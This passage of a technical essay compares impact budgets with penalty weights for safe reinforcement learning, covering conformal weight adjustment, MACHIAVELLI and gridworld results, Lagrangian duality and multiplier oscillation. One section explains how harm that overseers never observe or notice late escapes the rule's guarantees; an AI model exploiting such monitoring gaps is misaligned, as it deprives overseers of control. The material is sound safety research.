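Overman and Bayati apply the rule to their overseer-based version of AUP, which leaves out SCALE. Adjusting λ can replace a constant divisor, since doubling every penalty halves the λ the agent needs. But SCALE varies from one situation to the next, and a single λ that moves in small steps can't reproduce that variation.

One test used two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of interactive stories in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step the agent had about five choices. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice was in the game, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had 10 runs of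 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Every realized rate was within about three percentage points of its target. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at 5% to the short runs, which is consistent with the bound. The highest λ in those runs averaged 0.8 to 0.9, so a plausible guess for the safe weight in these games is about 1. With that weight, the bound would allow a rate of up to 16%. At a target of 15%, the agent lost no measurable reward in the first game but about a fifth of its reward in the second.

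These rates are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label violations, although MACHIAVELLI comes with human annotations. The same labels defined the baseline, so it scores 0% by construction. The results show that the rule can hold a labelled rate near its target, but not how often a person would have agreed with the labels. The proof also assumes losses of at most 1, whereas the experiment's loss counts avoidable violations, so an action with three of them has a loss of 3.

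The gridworld test compared the rule with a fixed weight. Each agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell over a 50-step seasonal cycle. A step counted as harmful if the agent ended it in a square containing any animals. Both agents used the same AUP-style penalty without SCALE, but one had a fixed λ of 0.2 and the other had a target rate of 22.5%.

| | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
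|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| Variation between runs (standard deviation) | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Total reward | 62 | 70 |
| Animals harmed in a 70-step summer trial | 88 | 61 |
| Animals harmed in a 70-step winter trial | 19 | 55 |

The adjusted agent earned more than the fixed-weight agent at almost the same rate of harm. In winter, when animals were scarce, the fixed-weight agent once waited 33 steps in a row, while the adjusted agent explored almost twice as many squares and harmed more animals. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. Over the two trials, the adjusted agent harmed 116 animals and the fixed-weight agent harmed 107. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it counts harmful steps, not animals.

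This environment was designed to expose the weakness of a fixed weight, so its results are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. It also doesn't fully meet the proof's assumption of a harmless baseline, because the baseline was to stay put, and staying in a square with animals in it counted as harm.

### When harm goes unseen

The rule responds only to harm that someone observes. If reviewers notice a random half of all harmful steps, the rule holds the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. If they never notice one kind of harm, that harm never raises λ. Raising λ in response to other harms may still suppress it, because the impact penalty applies to both, but the bound doesn't cover it. The designer has therefore reduced the problem with Krakovna and colleagues' hidden score but not eliminated it.

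Random labelling errors are less serious. Overman and Bayati show that errors that average out to zero add a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows, while consistent errors can add a permanent one. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D harmful steps to the bound. With the earlier settings, a delay of 30 steps raises the number of extra harmful steps from 11 to 41, and the limit after 100 steps from 16% to 46%.

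Some outcomes are never observed because there isn't enough capacity to follow up on all of them. For example, a hospital can monitor only a limited number of patients after treatment. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies this problem for systems that output a set of possible answers. The method chooses at random which cases to follow and gives their results more weight to make up for the missing ones. If it follows a quarter of cases, each result counts four times.

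The gap between the actual risk and the target then shrinks roughly as

$$\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{T}\right)^{K/(K+1)}$$

where d_max is the longest delay and K is now the number of cases the system can follow at once. With delays of up to 30 steps and 30,000 steps in all, and ignoring constant factors, following one case at a time leaves a gap of about 3 percentage points. Following seven leaves about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for following every case, which could mean tracking 31 at once. An overseer who can investigate only a few of an agent's actions might use the same approach, although Wang and Simeone didn't test it on agents.

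### Learning the limit from people

People who can't name a tolerable rate of harm may still be able to say which behaviour is acceptable. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from feedback on which of two runs is safer and whether each run is safe. They fix the limit at zero, so the learned cost has to be positive for unsafe runs and at most zero for safe ones. The same feedback therefore determines both the cost and what counts as exceeding the limit.

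A standard preference model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the costs of the worst ones. This matters because the agent has to keep its average cost within a limit. Li and colleagues use a margin to push the costs of unsafe runs further above zero, and adjust the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. The table compares average true costs on three robot navigation tasks. Only the agent in the second column had access to the true costs or limits.

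| Task (true limit) | Agent given the true costs | Li and colleagues | Standard preference model | Earlier method with safe/unsafe costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

Li and colleagues' agent came close to limits it had never seen. The earlier method was so cautious that its return fell below zero on the third task. But Li and colleagues assume noise-free, consistent feedback, which real reviewers are unlikely to provide.

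Demonstrations are more ambiguous. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same expert behaviour. If every expert driver stays under 50, the true limit might be 50 or 70. According to the paper, the usual solution is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely. Learning from demonstrations also doesn't always avoid the need to choose a number. In the method from *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the user still defines a cost threshold.

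*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that a constraint learned from experts covers both crashes and every position from which a crash has become inevitable, because experts avoid both. The size of this larger set depends on the vehicle, so a limit learned from a truck would keep a car with better brakes further from obstacles than necessary, while applying the car's limit to the truck could be dangerous.

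### Choosing the limit after training

A designer can also train one agent for a range of limits and choose the limit later. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the agent the limit as an input so it can respond to limits it didn't meet in training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to unfamiliar tasks, where the agent adapts from its recent experience without further training.

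Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, track the budget step by step. Their method first learns the lowest future cost that could follow each action, ignoring reward. The agent then observes its surroundings and remaining budget, and chooses only among actions whose lowest future cost fits within that budget. With 4 units left, it would rule out an action whose lowest future cost is 5. Training uses many randomly chosen budgets, so the same agent works for all of them. In random environments, their guarantee covers the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

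The method was trained only on recorded data and tested on 38 tasks, with three harm limits for each. Average observed harm was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. Of four other methods that adapt to different limits, only one stayed within the limit on average in every group. That one earned about the same reward as this method on the two groups of robot tasks, but little more than half as much on the driving tasks.

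With such an agent, a designer can try several limits and choose one by comparing the resulting reward and harm, without a separate training run for each. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on each action, calculated from the remaining budget and time, because a limit on the average still permits isolated unsafe actions.

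The conformal rule could also adjust the limit of such an agent, lowering it after harm and raising it otherwise. The proof would then require the agent to be reliably safe under the strictest limits, where these agents tend to fail. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main method kept to most budgets but exceeded some that were close to zero, and a competing method averaged a cost of about 6 on a budget of 1. A designer could avoid this problem by switching to a known safe action, such as the no-op, whenever the limit falls below the range in which the agent has been reliable.

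## Whether budgets only relocate the tuning of penalty weights

Many methods for training an agent to respect a budget work by finding a penalty weight, λ. The designer sets a limit of, say, 25 unsafe steps, and a Lagrangian algorithm raises or lowers λ until the agent takes about 25. If every budget has a weight that produces the same behaviour, choosing a budget is just an indirect way of choosing a weight, and it is fair to ask what the designer gains from it.

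### The weight that matches a budget

Write R(π) for a policy's expected reward, I(π) for its expected impact and B for the budget. The Lagrangian combines all three:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(I(\pi)-B\big)$$

L subtracts λ for each unit of impact above B and adds λ for each unit left unused. This differs from an ordinary penalty of λ per unit only by the constant λB, which is the same for every policy. An agent that maximizes L therefore behaves exactly like one with the ordinary penalty.

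Now let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach, and P(B) the best reward available within the budget. A policy within the budget has I(π) ≤ B, so its L is at least as high as its reward. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on P(B), and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0} d(\lambda)\;\ge\;P(B)$$

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the λ that solves the dual problem is the budget's shadow price, the extra reward per unit of budget from loosening it slightly. At a corner in P, a range of λ values can solve the dual problem. A slack budget has a shadow price of zero. Lagrangian training searches for the λ that solves the dual problem, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

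*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, although nonconvex problems usually do, as long as rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. If the designer measures impact against the no-op, the no-op has zero impact and so meets the second condition for any positive budget.

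The proof mixes the best policy for a budget of 2 with the best policy for a budget of 8. Some single policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often as an equal mixture of the two, so it earns their average reward and has an average impact of 5. P(5) is therefore at least halfway between P(2) and P(8). The same holds for any two budgets and any mixture, so the curve P never dips below a straight line between two of its points. At every budget, a line touches such a curve from above, and the slope of that line is the matching penalty weight.

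Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace the same set of trade-offs between reward and cost. They also show that using a neural network instead of arbitrary policies adds only a small gap if the network is flexible enough. This is the strongest support for the view that budgets only relocate the tuning. However, Paternain and colleagues also say that limits are often considerably simpler to specify. They compare choosing weights to designing a new reward, because the weighted sum is itself a reward that has to express every requirement at once.

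Lindner and colleagues discuss the same dual view. They describe λ as the multiplier on an implied set of constraints, so a designer can use it to communicate constraints to the agent, and they consider this a natural way to phrase some common safety problems. They also mention a Bayesian reading, in which λ controls how far the agent may move from prior knowledge. Duality guarantees that a matching weight exists, but the designer still has to find it. Lindner and colleagues don't reject either reading, but they call the usual way of finding λ, lowering it until the agent behaves as desired, insufficient because of the jump to unsafe behaviour that Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

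### Three plans that separate budgets from weights

Suppose an agent has three plans that resemble the paint robot's. Doing nothing has no utility and no impact, a modest plan has a utility of 0.4 and an impact of 5, and a large plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. The table shows each plan's score at several weights. The last column is the bound d(λ), which equals the best score plus 5λ for a budget of 5.

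| λ | Nothing | Modest | Large | Agent's choice | Bound d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | large | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | large | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | nothing or large | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | nothing | 0.6 |

No penalty weight λ makes the agent choose the modest plan, because that plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.08 and beats the large plan only if λ is above 0.12.

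With a cap of 5 on the impact of each run, the agent does choose the modest plan, for a utility of 0.4. A cap of 5 on expected impact is looser, as it was for the paint robot. It allows the agent to flip a coin between doing nothing and carrying out the large plan. The coin-flip has an average impact of 5 and an average utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to the modest plan.

The theorem applies to the cap on expected impact. The lowest bound in the table is 0.5, which is what the coin-flip earns, so the gap is zero and the shadow price is 0.1. When the cap applies to each run instead, the agent can earn at most 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.1. The shadow price is also uninformative there, because raising the cap from 5 to 6 gains nothing while raising it to 10 gains 0.6.

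Even for the cap on expected impact, knowing the right weight isn't enough to keep the agent within budget. At λ = 0.1, the agent is indifferent between doing nothing, the large plan and every mixture of the two. Always taking the large plan still achieves the best available score, but its impact is twice the budget. At λ = 0.099 the agent always takes the large plan, and at 0.101 it never does. The budget, unlike the weight, determines how often the agent takes the large plan.

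A penalty can reproduce the cap on each run if it applies only to overspending:

$$\text{utility}-\lambda\,\max(0,\ \text{impact}-5)$$

The large plan overspends by 5 units, so the modest plan wins at any λ above 0.12. The weight only has to be large enough, which is one reason Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed penalties. They call these principled methods of constrained optimization. But the designer has still chosen a budget, which is the 5 in the formula.

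The equivalence can also fail for limits on expected cost if the designer is unsure how the environment works and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability in the environment is known only to lie within a range. The duality gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. Designers of safety limits are often unsure about the environment, so this exception could matter in practice.

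### A price that never settles

If a Lagrangian algorithm adjusts λ after every run, the three-plan agent never learns the modest plan. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.008 times the difference between the run's impact and the budget of 5. The agent takes the large plan three times, which raises λ to 0.12. It then does nothing, which lowers λ to 0.08, and from then on it alternates between the large plan and doing nothing. After 100 runs it has taken the large plan 51 times, for an average impact of 5.1.

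The algorithm solves the problem it was given only while the updates continue. If the designer stops at λ = 0.08 and deploys that agent, it takes the large plan on every run, whereas the agent produced by the next update does nothing.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in very simple tasks. In one, an agent moves between a hub and two regions it must monitor. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It earns reward for time at the hub but must spend at least a third of its time in each region. The best policy is to flip a coin at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places.

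The agent can't learn to spend a third of its time in each region from fixed weights. Each region's weight is a bonus for time spent there. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the hub as often as it can, and neither region gets its third. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that region and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every step is worth the same wherever the agent is, so the right policy ties with all the others and the agent can't identify it from the weights.

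An unconstrained problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a constrained problem often requires randomness. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore expect such ties to be widespread. To address this, they train one agent to respond to any value of the multipliers and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. The multipliers then record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

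That remedy suits monitoring, where time spent in a region today can make up for neglecting it yesterday. It suits an impact budget much less, because a limit on average impact lets an agent offset drastic action on Tuesday by doing nothing on Monday, even though the inaction does not make the drastic action more acceptable.

Limits on averages can hide bad runs in trained agents too. *Saute RL* (2022) aims for safety on almost every run by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes. The table shows the costs per episode recorded while training a simulated car to reach a goal without running into hazards.

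| Method | Average cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Cost at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with PID control, a refinement of the Lagrangian update, had a lower average cost than the unconstrained agent but a higher cost at the 99th percentile. The average task scores were similar for all five agents, between 2.7 and 3.0, so a limit on each run had little effect on task scores in this environment. It may lower them much more where useful plans carry more risk.

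### What a designer gains by naming an amount

A more practical claim for budgets is that they are easier to choose, even where a matching weight exists.

Part of a budget's advantage is that it stays valid when the reward is rescaled, as the rescaling test showed. A designer can also state a budget before training. "At most 5 units on each run" describes an outcome, and people who know nothing about the reward can debate it. A weight of 0.1 only sets the trade-off between reward and impact, so the resulting impact depends on which plans the agent finds. In the example, lowering the weight from 0.101 to 0.099 raises the impact from 0 to 10.

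The other advantage is accountability. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a stated limit is a true-or-false claim about the finished model, so outsiders can check and contest it. Anyone who relaxes the limit has to change that number openly, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that nobody explicitly approved.

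A cap on each run is easiest to check, since one run with an impact above 5 shows a violation. A limit on the average takes longer to check. The coin-flip agent's impact is either 0 or 10, and after 100 runs its measured average still has a standard error of 0.5, so an inspector could easily mistake a true average of 5.5 for 5. A model that meets a limit on its training data may violate it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, and penalties have the same problem.

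The sceptic's best reply is that most of the difficulty is in choosing the number 5 and its unit, and that both choices are value judgements. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, illustrate the problem with a scenario from Stuart Armstrong in which an AI realizes that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off course, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, then killing every human would add almost nothing to the total. A budget in that unit would be easy to state and check but useless, because any sensible unit has to reflect which changes people care about.

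Naiff and Goel still expect people to agree more about impact than about value. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a high-impact act. Where people disagree, a cautious designer could count an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This would help the designer choose a unit, but not decide how many units to allow.

Ramirez and colleagues also make a concession that weakens the case for impact budgets. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements with a meaningful threshold, but say that penalties may be better for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. A 1% limit on the chance of losing a vehicle is a requirement of the first kind. Measured impact is a proxy with no clear threshold, unless the designer has some reason, such as the gap between useful and catastrophic plans discussed earlier, to think that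 harm becomes serious at a particular level. A designer without such a reason may choose B by asking how much impact the task is worth, which is the same question they would ask to set a penalty weight.

### When a cap beats a price

Economists have studied a similar choice. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), Martin Weitzman compared whether a planner should steer a producer by announcing a price or by ordering a fixed quantity. The producer learns its true costs before it acts, but the planner must decide without knowing them. Weitzman didn't write about artificial agents, so applying his comparison to impact budgets is an inference.

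Let the agent play the producer. Each additional unit of impact brings a smaller task gain than the one before, and the gain falls by g per unit. Each additional unit also does more harm than the one before, and the harm rises by h per unit. The designer sets either a cap or a weight that would be ideal if the task were worth what it is expected to be worth. The value of a unit of impact then turns out to differ from that expectation by a random amount with variance σ². If the cap is always binding, the weight's average advantage over it is

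$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(g-h)}{2g^2}$$

The cap is therefore better when h is larger than g, meaning that harm accelerates faster than the task gain levels off. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't change the ranking, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about the task.

Suppose the expected best impact is 5 units, and each unit then turns out to be worth 4 points more than expected. The first two rows of the table show what happens if the task really is that valuable, and the last two show what happens if the extra 4 points come from an error in the reward. Losses are in points, compared with the best possible choice.

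| Case | Best impact | Impact with cap | Impact with weight | Loss with cap | Loss with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steeply (g = 1, h = 3) | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Harm rises gently (g = 3, h = 1) | 6 | 5 | 6.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Steep, but the reward is wrong | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 32 |
| Gentle, but the reward is wrong | 5 | 5 | 6.3 | 0 | 3.6 |

For small harms that add up, such as scuff marks on a floor, a penalty weight lets the agent cause a little more harm when the task is worth it. A cap is much safer for harms that become catastrophic beyond some level.

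The last two rows go beyond Weitzman's comparison, in which producers know their own costs. An agent with a faulty reward responds to gains that don't exist, and then the cap does better regardless of the slopes. This is the smooth version of the earlier case in which a designer mistakenly gave a catastrophe a utility of 100. Since impact budgets exist mainly to protect against faulty rewards, Weitzman's analysis probably understates the case for a cap. The analysis also assumes that the designer can set the cap at about the right level. A cap of 50 offers no protection if harm becomes catastrophic at 10.

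### Experiments with limits and fixed weights

Roy and colleagues ran a grid search over fixed weights, which failed once there were three requirements. They also trained agents with limits on how often each behaviour occurred, and let the algorithm find the weights. Agents given one limit at a time met it and learned the task within 3 million steps, although some limits, such as staying off lava, slowed learning considerably.

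With five limits at once, the agent met all of them but didn't do its task. It had learned a trivial behaviour that broke no limits, and nearly every way to improve on it broke one temporarily. The researchers then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short, the weight on this requirement grew, as it did for any violated limit. This led the agent to break limits temporarily as it moved towards a policy that met all six requirements. Learning was faster still when they applied that weight to the main reward, which gives credit for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. The same approach later worked with four limits in a larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

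These results favour limits, but the comparison is uneven. The agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each agent in the grid search. Roy and colleagues also had to invent the extra requirement after the standard method failed. Still, a designer can state "reach the goal 99% of the time" without knowing the scale of the other costs.

Ramirez and colleagues ran a more direct comparison outside reinforcement learning, training a classifier to be as accurate as possible while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a Lagrangian method.

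No penalty coefficient came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the Lagrangian method, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that satisfied the requirement. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might find a good coefficient between 1 and 2.15, but argues that a usable step size was easier to find.

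Repeated training usually takes more computation than any other part of tuning a penalty weight. In another example from *Position*, a designer wants a neural network to use half its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty by repeatedly halving the search range took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. The constrained method added about 5% to the computation per run in the classification task and under 2% in this one. *Position* is a position paper, and its examples were selected to illustrate its argument, so the ratio of 15 to 0 is not an estimate of how often limits work better.

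*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from reinforcement learning, because it compares automatic updates with the best fixed weight instead of a poor one. On four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, the researchers trained agents at a wide range of fixed weights and averaged the results over 10 training runs. They defined the best fixed weight for each task as the one at which the average cost crossed the limit. They then trained agents whose weight adjusted automatically.

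The best weight differed from task to task, and only weights close to it gave a high return within the limit. The automatic method matched the best fixed weight on two tasks, circling an area and reaching a goal. On the other two, pressing buttons and pushing a box, it did better than any fixed weight that met the limit. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to learning taking a very different path when the weight changes. This may be because a weight that starts low lets the agent learn the task before the penalty discourages it, as in the SafeLife experiments.

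At least on these tasks, even a designer who knew the best penalty weight would have gained nothing over one who stated the limit. The study doesn't show that 25 was a sensible limit, and no algorithm can correct a badly chosen limit.

### Limits that no policy can meet

A limit can be impossible to meet, unlike a weight, which always produces some behaviour. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier on the constraint kept growing, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. The researchers switched to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps, but the agent didn't recover in the remaining 2.5 million.

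They prevented the collapse by making all the weights, including the task's, add up to 1. An impossible limit can then take most of the total weight but can't make the updates arbitrarily large. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful warning that the limit may be impossible, and a fixed penalty gives no such warning.

An agent can always meet an impact budget measured from the no-op by doing nothing. Meeting the budget can become impossible once the designer also requires a minimum level of success. In the three-plan example, no policy with an average impact of at most 5 can have an average utility above 0.5. If the designer required 0.6, the penalty weights on impact and failure would both keep rising indefinitely. The designer would have to decide which requirement to relax, which is the trade-off that the budget was supposed to avoid.

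### Oscillation and the new settings

Automatic methods add settings of their own. The example in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for the SafePO software library, sets a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. According to the OmniSafe library's documentation, also titled *Lagrangian Methods*, designers often have to set the last two by hand, and results are sensitive to them. Much as with a fixed weight, the agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and otherwise it may violate the limit.

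The multiplier also tends to overshoot because it adds up past violations. It keeps rising until the agent is back within the limit, and by then it is too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the multiplier drifts down, and the violations return. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that methods learning from stored experience often show these swings and repeatedly return to high-reward, high-risk behaviour.

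Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering, where engineers would call the standard update integral control. Their PID version sets the weight from three quantities:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,S_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\big)$$

Here ξ is the current overspend, S is the accumulated overspend and Δ is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. The first term responds immediately, and the last raises the weight while the cost is still climbing, before the agent has gone far over the limit. The designer has to choose three constants instead of one step size. Spoor and colleagues think PID control shifts the stability problem instead of solving it. They found that it can reduce the oscillation, but that it needs careful tuning and doesn't consistently beat the simpler update.

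Later controllers may do better. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* presents a method designed to reject disturbances, which includes the standard and PID updates as special cases. In its most favourable comparisons, it reports 74% fewer safety violations and 67% lower average costs. Another approach adds a penalty on the violation itself, much like the overspending penalty in the three-plan example. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent form of damping to solve a small problem at every limit they tried. The standard update never settles on that problem, and no fixed penalty can solve it. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning and met the limits on all the tasks it tested.

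Some of the tuning has therefore moved from the weight to the algorithm that adjusts it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the new settings are less dangerous to get wrong, because a bad step size makes the agent solve the right problem poorly, while a bad penalty coefficient makes it solve the wrong problem. A designer can tune a step size by checking whether the agent meets its limit, but no comparable test exists for a weight on its own. The argument is convincing for agents that train in simulation, but when a robot learns in a real factory, each overshoot of the multiplier's target causes a period of real spills, so a badly chosen step size does harm before anyone can correct it.
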